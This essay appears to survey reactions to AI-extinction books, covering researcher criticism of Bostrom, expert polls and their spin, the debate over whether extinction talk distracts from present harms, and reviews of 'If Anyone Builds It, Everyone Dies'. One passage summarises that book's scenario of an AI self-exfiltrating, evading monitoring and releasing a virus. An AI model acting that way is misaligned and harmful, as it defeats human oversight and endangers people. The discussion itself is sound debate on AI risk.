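The AI researchers' irritation was evident in 2016, when Bostrom spoke at the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016), an AI researcher at Duke University, called him the most controversial speaker there in recent memory. Conitzer saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others argued for keeping an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most people shrugged and went back to work.

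On a panel after the talk, Etzioni got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had been "blissfully devoid of any data", though he granted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI president who had taken a Musk-funded safety grant, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately thinking of all the ways to abuse it.

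Conitzer explains the hostility as researchers protecting a reputation that had taken decades to rebuild. More than once, early AI researchers promised far too much, then lost funding and academic respect when their methods failed on real problems. Many people who worked on machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers, and the rest learned to avoid anything that looked like hype and to win respect by solving well-defined problems a little better than before. Then a philosopher published a popular book that contained no experiments, and every other news article about AI seemed to carry a picture from *The Terminator*.

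Conitzer, who also held one of the Musk-funded grants, did not think this excused them from the debate. Most of the field had dismissed the line of research that led to deep learning, so its sense of what was realistic had recently been quite wrong. He thought Vardi's point was excellent but said it "cuts both ways", since there must also be risks nobody has thought of yet.

This shows that many AI researchers had little respect for Bostrom's ideas, but the book can only have lowered their respect for the field if they had more before it came out. There is little sign that they did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called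 it "substantial". The researchers at Asilomar in 2009 were also mostly sceptical. The people who complained that the conference was lending Bostrom credibility thought he was gaining standing.

Khatchadourian offers better evidence of harm to the field. He found that more researchers were starting to suspect there were serious questions to address, but that it was difficult to take a middle position in public, partly because of the "polarized atmosphere Bostrom's book had helped to create". The technology writer Jaron Lanier, then at Microsoft, told him that the subject was "really about religion" and that one doesn't like to criticize other people's religions. A researcher who was mildly worried about AI might reasonably keep quiet if colleagues were likely to treat that worry as religious.

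### From "possible" to "likely"

Unlike critics who thought superintelligence was far away, Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI himself, expected it within one or two decades. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) accepted that a superintelligence is possible, could improve itself and would be hard for people to predict, but he objected that Bostrom moved from saying disaster was possible to implying it was likely. He summarized Bostrom's answer in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as "maybe". He also quoted a passage about an AI becoming superintelligent within days, in which nobody notices anything "before the game is already lost". The passage does not consider that the AI might be friendly.

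Goertzel replied to the orthogonality thesis that physics also allows, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao. He argued that what matters is which minds people will actually build, and that people will design and teach those minds. On instrumental convergence, he asked what share of possible minds counts as a "wide range". He said it could be 90% or 0.01%, and nobody knows enough to say. Goertzel thought Bostrom was so careful never to write anything that could be proved wrong that the book hinted at conclusions its arguments could not support.

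Bostrom's defenders can answer that his case for research doesn't depend on doom being likely, because a chance of a few per cent is enough when everyone's lives are at stake. They can add that he calls many of the book's points "probably wrong". This defence justifies the research but not the chapter title. Goertzel also had something to lose, because Bostrom suggested that a safe project might have to be tightly controlled, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated, and Goertzel's own project was open-source.

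His review still counts against the view that the book made AI risk look like science fiction. He found nearly all its main ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and thought Bostrom had made readers take seriously themes that would "normally reek of SF". He called the book excellent and would have put it on a reading list of five to ten books about the future of AI.

The most famous objection is a joke by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In early 2015 he said that he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* reports his explanation that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work on it productively now. This was a modest claim about how he spent his own time. When he repeated the joke in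 March 2016, he added that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the question, "but I don't want to be on it", according to Fortune (2016). Etzioni made the joke harsher in a talk, saying that Ng had compared such work to disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars.

Russell replied that people are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. This answers Ng's view that it was too early to start, but Ng could still ask what a safety researcher should do day to day. Ng also described a different danger from the one in the books. He spoke of AI turning "evil" and said, in Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, that there was no clear path to AI becoming sentient. Bostrom and Russell were worried about a capable machine with a badly chosen goal, which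 could be dangerous without malice or consciousness. Ng may have been answering the films and headlines more than the books, though authors who write about paperclips conquering the universe are partly to blame if people confuse them.

Etzioni did address the argument, objecting in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system can be very good at answering questions without having plans of its own, much as Karnofsky had once argued about tools and agents. Bostrom replies in Khatchadourian that even a machine built only to answer questions might have "agent-like processes" inside it. Neither of them could test this in 2015. Companies have since built AI agents because customers want them, so intelligence and autonomy may arrive together even if they are separable in theory.

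Etzioni had a stake in the debate, because Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had set up Etzioni's institute in 2014 partly to counter the message that AI could menace humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports. But many researchers outside the institute agreed with him. In 2017 Pedro Domingos, a well-known machine learning researcher, sided with Mark Zuckerberg against Musk in their public argument about AI. *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) quotes Domingos as saying of Musk, "Many of us have tried to educate him", and places most mainstream AI researchers on Zuckerberg's side.

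Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed researchers who did share the worry, to show that it was not confined to outsiders. They included David McAllester, who had worked on AI for decades and thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves. A list of names can't show how common a view is, so both sides turned to polls.

### Two polls of the experts

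Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist. They then assumed that it existed and divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

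Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, or 31%. The average respondent gave an 18% probability to existential catastrophe and another 13% to a result that was bad on balance. The paper's summary rounds the sum of these to "about one in three", but two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller or Bostrom had helped organize or host. The researchers at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who had the highest response rate (65%), put 24% on catastrophe. The hundred most-cited AI researchers were the group whose respect was in question. Only 29 of them replied, and on average they put 8% on catastrophe, 13% on "on balance bad" and 60% on the two good outcomes.

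The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented. The press then made the results sound firmer than they were. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) told readers what "AI scientists strongly expect" based on the 29 replies. The security company Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) reported an average probability as a proportion of experts. If every respondent had put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, the average would be the same, but none would have expected it to happen.

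Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016. The AAAI wrote on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll had one question. Etzioni gave the fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

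| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 80 of 193 (41%) |
| Eminent technical researchers | 29 of the 100 most cited | All 80 |
| Event | AI that can do most human professions | Superintelligence |
| Timing | Median year for a 50% chance: 2040 overall, 2050 among the most cited | Within 10 years: 0%; 10–25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
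| Effect on humanity | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad result: 31% overall, 21% among the most cited | Not asked |

Etzioni combined the last two answers and reported in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His headline was that the experts don't think it is a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the fellows' comments, including one in which a fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats that comment.

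Russell was one of the 80, and he had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe replied to the article in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, then reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. By that reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom believed in the risk, since Bostrom thought the experts in his own poll had put too little weight on late dates. Nobody, they argued, would ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years off. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

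Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and Etzioni's response did not really answer it. He apologized for printing the Trump comparison, as he had already done privately to Bostrom, and said everyone agreed on the need for data. But Dafoe and Russell were less careful about the weaknesses of Bostrom's poll. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, without mentioning that this could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni had heard from nearly three times as many eminent researchers, but hadn't asked them about the risk. In a later survey that Slate Star Codex discusses, about 70% of researchers accepted Russell's basic argument.

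### How the forecasts have fared

Only one of the four answers in Etzioni's poll can be checked so far. The ten-year period ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, so the fellows were right that it would not arrive by then. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it is still not much smarter than the best people in "practically every field". The 7.5% who chose 10 to 25 years could still be proved right by 2041.

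The median answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, which was the likely outcome at those odds. It still hasn't arrived in 2026, since AI can do much of the work in many office jobs but can't do most manual trades. The dates by which respondents gave it a 50% chance are still well ahead. A reader in 2016 could reasonably have agreed with Berke's complaint that human-level AI is always 20 or 30 years away, but it would be harder to agree now.

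The sceptics' informal remarks have held up less well than their poll. In 2015 Etzioni told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would expect "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could hold a conversation and write working programs. He may have meant AI that matches people at everything, but "remotely" made his claim too strong. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the same reporter that AI was "eons away".

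Etzioni later named the evidence that would worry him, as his critics had wanted. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his warning signs, which he called canaries in the coal mine: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models solved the pronoun puzzles years ago, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. As for the first sign, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development the month before, under human supervision. AI doctors are the hardest to judge, because people often consult chatbots about their health, but in most places the law still requires a human to sign the prescription.

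Geoffrey Hinton's forecast changed the most. He told Bostrom in 2015 that AI would come "no sooner than 2070". In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported him saying that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. His view on control had hardly changed. He told Khatchadourian in 2015 that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

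## The view that the books distract from present harms and serve the industry

Etzioni and Ng thought the books were alarming people about something decades away. Other critics think people are right to be alarmed about AI, but that the books blame the wrong thing. These critics focus on harms that AI already causes or is said to cause, such as wrongful arrests, fake pornography, lost jobs and heavy energy use. Particular companies and officials are responsible for these harms, and the critics say that a story about machines escaping everyone's control excuses them.

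Critics make three independent claims. The first is that talk of extinction draws concern and resources away from present harms. The second is that it advertises AI products, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. The third is that it helps companies choose their own regulators, because a danger that only insiders understand seems to need insiders to manage it.

Critics aim this argument mostly at open letters, interviews and hearings, where the authors' ideas often appear, and less at the books. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study, is an exception. One expert in it said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books have "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

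### Four versions of the complaint

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made this argument before most of the critics' books came out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others on the dangers of language models. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

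In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement and say that supporters of AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks instead. A reader can accept this recommendation without accepting the historical argument. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays on X-rays, but they can't test a general intelligence as fully because nobody can list everything it should do.

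In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna start with a meeting at the US Capitol in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes a guess look like a measurement, and call it "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They then describe people whom AI has already harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driving licence to a thief on video. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match, although she was eight months pregnant and the thief on the video was visibly not pregnant. Bender and Hanna also describe apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and software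 that the Israeli military used to pick targets in Gaza.

In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". In her account, both believe that a powerful AI is coming and that nobody can stop it. This describes some people in the AI companies well, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote IABIED because they think people can stop it.

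Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on whether the warnings are correct than on who benefits from them. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* praises their book *AI Snake Oil* for taking the doomers' arguments "head-on", and contrasts it with sceptics who doubt AI in general. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, finds the two very worried about some harms of generative AI but quite optimistic about its potential. They have since described AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". If they are right, the books' warnings are mistaken even if everyone who repeats them is sincere.

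Karen Hao's objection is about power. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she divides believers in AGI into "boomers" and "doomers". She says both groups think AGI is coming soon and therefore conclude that "they need to be the ones to control the technology". Hendrix (2025) interviewed her in *Decolonizing the Future* about *Empire of AI*, which compares companies such as OpenAI to colonial empires, each claiming that it alone can lead people to heaven and keep them out of hell. Hao met Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Kenya for an OpenAI contractor at about $2 an hour. He had to read and classify 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products. The work damaged him badly, and his wife left him.

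But Hao supports smaller AI systems that communities have agreed to. She admires Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that asked its community whether they wanted a speech recognition system and then trained one on a couple of hundred hours of donated recordings. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, want people to give up the term "artificial intelligence".

### The case returns in 2026

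The complaint was extended to AI executives in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, all called for AI development to slow down, as alarm about AI also reached Washington. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that it didn't matter whether the executives were sincere, because talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres, and some wanted AI out of classrooms.

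Lennard leaves motives aside, so saying that the executives are sincere does not answer her argument. But the opposition she describes developed during more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so the warnings cannot have distracted people very thoroughly. She could answer that the opposition would have come sooner or been stronger without them.

Three weeks later, Philip Ball noted in the Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the claims causing the panic were not new, and named *Superintelligence* and IABIED as earlier sources. He wondered why these claims had suddenly had such an impact when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, repeated them on resigning from Anthropic. Ball complained that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. In its summary under the headline, the magazine calls the danger "a story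 imposed by the AI industry itself".

The dates don't support that summary. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence long before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI. The founders took, or at least heard, the story from writers outside the industry. Ball himself argues more carefully that the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

Ball's article matters more for the credibility of safety researchers because he treats a job in the industry as a reason for suspicion. A reader who agrees with him will trust a safety researcher less for working at Anthropic.

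### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various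 outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. Only the June study asked about all three.

People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Reading them did not lower people's ratings for immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller amount in June that could easily have been chance. Participants in June still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones after reading about extinction.

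One result did fit the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if none of the effects were real. After a correction for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June study found an increase of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June study could have missed a drop of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42. The comparison is imperfect because participants each rated only one immediate harm in May but all of them in June.

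In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made the sensibly qualified claim that talk about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The five headlines used in the experiments are very different from a book. A reader who finishes IABIED and accepts its argument has a reason to treat facial recognition as a secondary concern, and no headline would have given her that reason. But most people only hear about these books in the news, and the experiments do resemble reading news coverage.

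Participants also did not have to choose between harms when rating them. They could give every harm the highest score, but a senator can hold only so many hearings and a foundation can spend its money only once. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes or sign a petition, which comes closer to making them choose, but their article tests the distraction claim on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Schumer's question about p(doom) is a small example of what the experiments could not measure, because it took time that the people in the room could have used to discuss something else.

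Seven scholars, most of them philosophers, restated the distraction claim as a formal argument about institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if the talk does all this, it distracts from present harms. The scholars examined whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

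They found little support for most of the distraction claim. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a blog post in which Erich Grunewald found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. They admit there may have been some distraction.

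These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction, but not how much more the politicians would have done if nobody had. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter that Gebru attacked. Because the authors deliberately did not attribute their version of the argument to any particular critic, Gebru or Bender could say that it isn't hers.

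Some lawmakers have adopted the critics' position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### Where the scepticism is published

Swoboda and colleagues also noticed that critics of existential risk mostly write for popular media, and that hardly any scholarly publications set out their case systematically. They state this as background and did not count publications. They mention one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Gebru and Torres's paper in First Monday, an academic journal, is arguably another. *AI Snake Oil* came from a university press. Nature also argued against "doomsday" talk in 2023, but in an editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's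 conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

If the observation is broadly right, it weakens the common complaint that the warning books' authors took their case to the public instead of to other scholars, because many of their opponents have done the same. It also means that researchers who have come across the claim that extinction is a distraction probably did so in an interview or opinion piece, without the definitions and evidence needed to check it.

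### Whether fear sells AI

The marketing claim has some circumstantial support. Bender and Hanna report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their total investment. Swoboda and colleagues describe Gebru's distrust of people who invested in AI companies, praised the technology's potential and then began to warn about it. Hao gives the most specific evidence. She says that when Altman was planning OpenAI, he could not match Google's money, so he attracted researchers with a non-profit and a mission to benefit all of humanity. Altman had recently been warning about superhuman AI, and a danger on that scale would make such a mission far more attractive to a talented recruit.

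ChatGPT, though, explains the investment better than fear does. Swoboda and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the resulting faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

IABIED is a particularly poor advertisement for AI companies, because its message is that nobody should build superintelligence, and an investor who believed it would want to sell. Coxon's accusation that his former employers were "gambling with our lives" is also poor publicity for them. Still, a reader who only half believes the book might remember that AI is powerful and forget the call to help stop it. An experiment could test whether reading a warning makes people more willing to buy AI products or invest in AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi measured how powerful participants thought AI was, but not whether they wanted to spend money on it.

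Some claims about AI that critics dismissed as hype have also started to come true. *The AI Con*, finished in late 2024, gives the promise that AI is "on the verge of doing science for us" as an example of hype, and jokes that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner". AI has since produced results in mathematics, and driverless taxis have arrived. These advances don't show that AI will kill anyone, and they don't undo the harm to Robert Williams. But critics can no longer assume that a large claim about AI's abilities must be a sales pitch.

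Altman's record suggests that fear is not a dependable way to sell AI. In 2023 he warned the Senate about the dangers and asked for regulation. Two years later he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, wrote that Altman was now acting as if AI posed "no major downside risks". If warnings of extinction had been selling the product, he would have had little reason to drop them. In September 2026 he was warning people again. This pattern fits Lennard's suspicion that executives talk about doom when it suits them, but it is little evidence about authors whose message has stayed the same.

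### Whether companies get to choose their regulators

In his 2023 testimony, Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models. A licence costs a large company relatively little and may keep a small competitor out, so the critics had reason to be wary. Altman had also wanted regulation to favour the "good guys" in 2015, when he was recommending Bostrom's book and about to start OpenAI. Of the three claims, this one shows the clearest connection between a warning book and what a company did.

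But the industry has not acted as if laws to prevent extinction would be good for business. Newsom said that the bill he vetoed might burden California's AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually got their way by downplaying risks. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, attacked Altman in 2025 for "opposing all meaningful regulation". Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, which no company could turn into a licensing scheme that favors it. Bender and Hanna note that even Schumer's meeting included civil rights groups along with people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

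Many people who worry about extinction also work on present harms. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media. In *Human Compatible*, Russell's main example of a machine with the wrong objective is social media, and he has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* blames the economics of the AI industry for the risk of extinction, a position close to Hao's. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. But it also finds that people often define AI safety as mainly about catastrophes from future systems, so the critics did not invent the boundary.

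The two camps remain socially far apart. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing technology critic who has called apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. When Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Yet members of Stop AI, a group that fears extinction, have been arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg believes that safety researchers are also sincere, but thinks they are hard to believe because they discuss the possible death of everyone so calmly.

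## The dispute over stating extinction bluntly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), and they meant it literally. Bostrom and Russell had been more guarded, so IABIED is the best test so far of whether stating the danger bluntly damages the field's credibility. The test is imperfect because the book is also extremely confident and written in an unusual style, and a reviewer who hated the style might not have objected to the bluntness.

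### Three parts and one sentence

The central sentence, as Kraus (2025) quotes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is conditional. If anyone anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The authors think somebody will eventually build one but do not say when.

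The first of the book's three parts explains why they expect this. They say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces and lays traps as if it did. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will also make it want things in this sense, but that nobody can predict what it will want. Evolution favoured people who ate nourishing food and had children, yet humans invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting something only loosely connected with helpfulness. The mismatch would show once the AI had options it never had in training.

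The authors argue that most such goals would kill people as a side effect. A machine might, for example, use up the oxygen or produce too much waste heat. They compare a war between people and a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army.

The second part is a story about an AI called Sable. It is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics when the book came out. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, and gets access to biology laboratories. It then releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. Eventually it improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. The authors stress that this is only one way it could happen.

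The third part is about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the technical problem to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, a reactor can run away faster than people can react, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker. They conclude that nobody now knows enough to solve the problem. They want an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor any group of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Companies were already training their largest models on tens of thousands of chips. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and governments would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

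The title leaves out the conditions in the book's central sentence, so a reader who sees only the cover is told that everyone dies if anyone builds it, by any method and at any time. The authors think the conditions will hold unless something changes, so the title is not dishonest, but it is harder to defend than the central sentence.

### Whom plain speaking wins over

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, describes a "fairly bitter schism" among people who fear AI. She compares it to the quarrel between progressive and centrist Democrats. The side she likens to the centrists, whom the blogger Scott Alexander calls incrementalists, think Yudkowsky's side holds extreme views that put people off, and they expect some of those views to turn out wrong. They would rather study AI as it becomes more capable,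 confirm or rule out the worst predictions, and press for regulation as the evidence comes in. This requires professors, companies and officials to remain willing to talk to them, and a company is unlikely to let people inspect its models if they want the government to close it.

According to Piper, Yudkowsky thinks the incrementalists are acting the way a sensible person is supposed to act instead of responding to the danger. If a plane had a 50-50 chance of crashing, he would ground it before letting engineers run tests. He also thinks they have misjudged the public, because asking companies to agree to voluntary audits makes their warning that AI might end life on Earth hard to believe. He expects people to trust someone whose demands match their warning, and points out that many Americans already dislike AI. Piper says she has "no idea who is right" about public opinion.

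Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, offered anecdotal support for Yudkowsky. The AI researcher Joscha Bach had asked whether anyone could name a more extreme view of AI risk than the book's. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025) quotes Habryka's reply that most of the worried people he happens to talk to want more drastic measures, such as a ban on all AI image generators. The public may find a ban on superintelligence less shocking than policy experts do, although the people Habryka talks to are not a random sample.

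The two strategies also follow from different estimates of the danger. In an invented example, one campaigner thinks the risk of extinction is 95%, that modest rules would reduce it to 94%, and that a worldwide ban would reduce it to 15%. If the rules have a 50% chance of passing and the ban only 2%, the ban is still the better cause, since it lowers the expected risk by 1.6 percentage points and the rules by 0.5. Another campaigner puts the risk at 20% and thinks modest rules would halve it. With the same chances of passing, the rules would lower her expected risk by 5 points and the ban by at most 0.4. Both choices are sensible given the campaigners' beliefs. But the calculation leaves out whether demanding a ban makes modest rules harder to pass, which is what the two sides disagree about.

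Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that stating the risk of extinction bluntly hurts the field's credibility. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he notes that movements have often won by demanding things that respectable people considered out of the question. His examples are the abolition of slavery, communism and fascism. He thinks opponents will use the field's most extreme member to discredit everyone else in it, whatever that member says. But his examples are all movements that succeeded, and judging how well the tactic works would also require counting the movements that made extreme demands and failed.

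The incrementalists also argue that safety researchers could lose lawmakers' trust. If researchers announce that everyone will die, and the next few generations of AI are useful and mostly harmless, lawmakers may have stopped listening by the time a dangerous one arrives. A harmless chatbot can't refute IABIED, whose claim is only about superintelligence, but most people will not keep track of that condition.

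MIRI, the authors' institute, replies that it isn't exaggerating. The book's advertising used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating", and Mowshowitz vouches for the authors' sincerity. This answers the charge that they say more than they believe, but the evidence may not support what they believe, and a lawmaker who later feels misled may not care whether they were sincere. Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Mowshowitz thinks the title is probably true but agrees that the authors are overconfident. He calls this a reasonable mistake and says that people should report the confidence they have.

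### What the reviewers made of it

The New York Times and the Guardian published opposing reviews of the book. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Stephen Marche compared it in the Times to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being trapped with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction reviews editor, found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it.

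People who already feared superintelligence disagreed almost as sharply. Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, who describes herself as worried, rejected the book in *More Was Possible* (2025). Shakeel Hashim, reviewing it for the AI newsletter Transformer, thought its warning was right but its prose "unbearably smug". 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critical "Mini-review" by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. A safety researcher whose review Mowshowitz summarizes did not accept the thesis but strongly liked the book's first two parts.

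| Reviewer | Outlet | The thesis | The writing | Recommends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Shariatmadari | The Guardian | Hard to swallow, but deserves a hearing | Clear | Yes |
| Stephen Marche | The New York Times | Dismissive | Like a Scientology manual | No |
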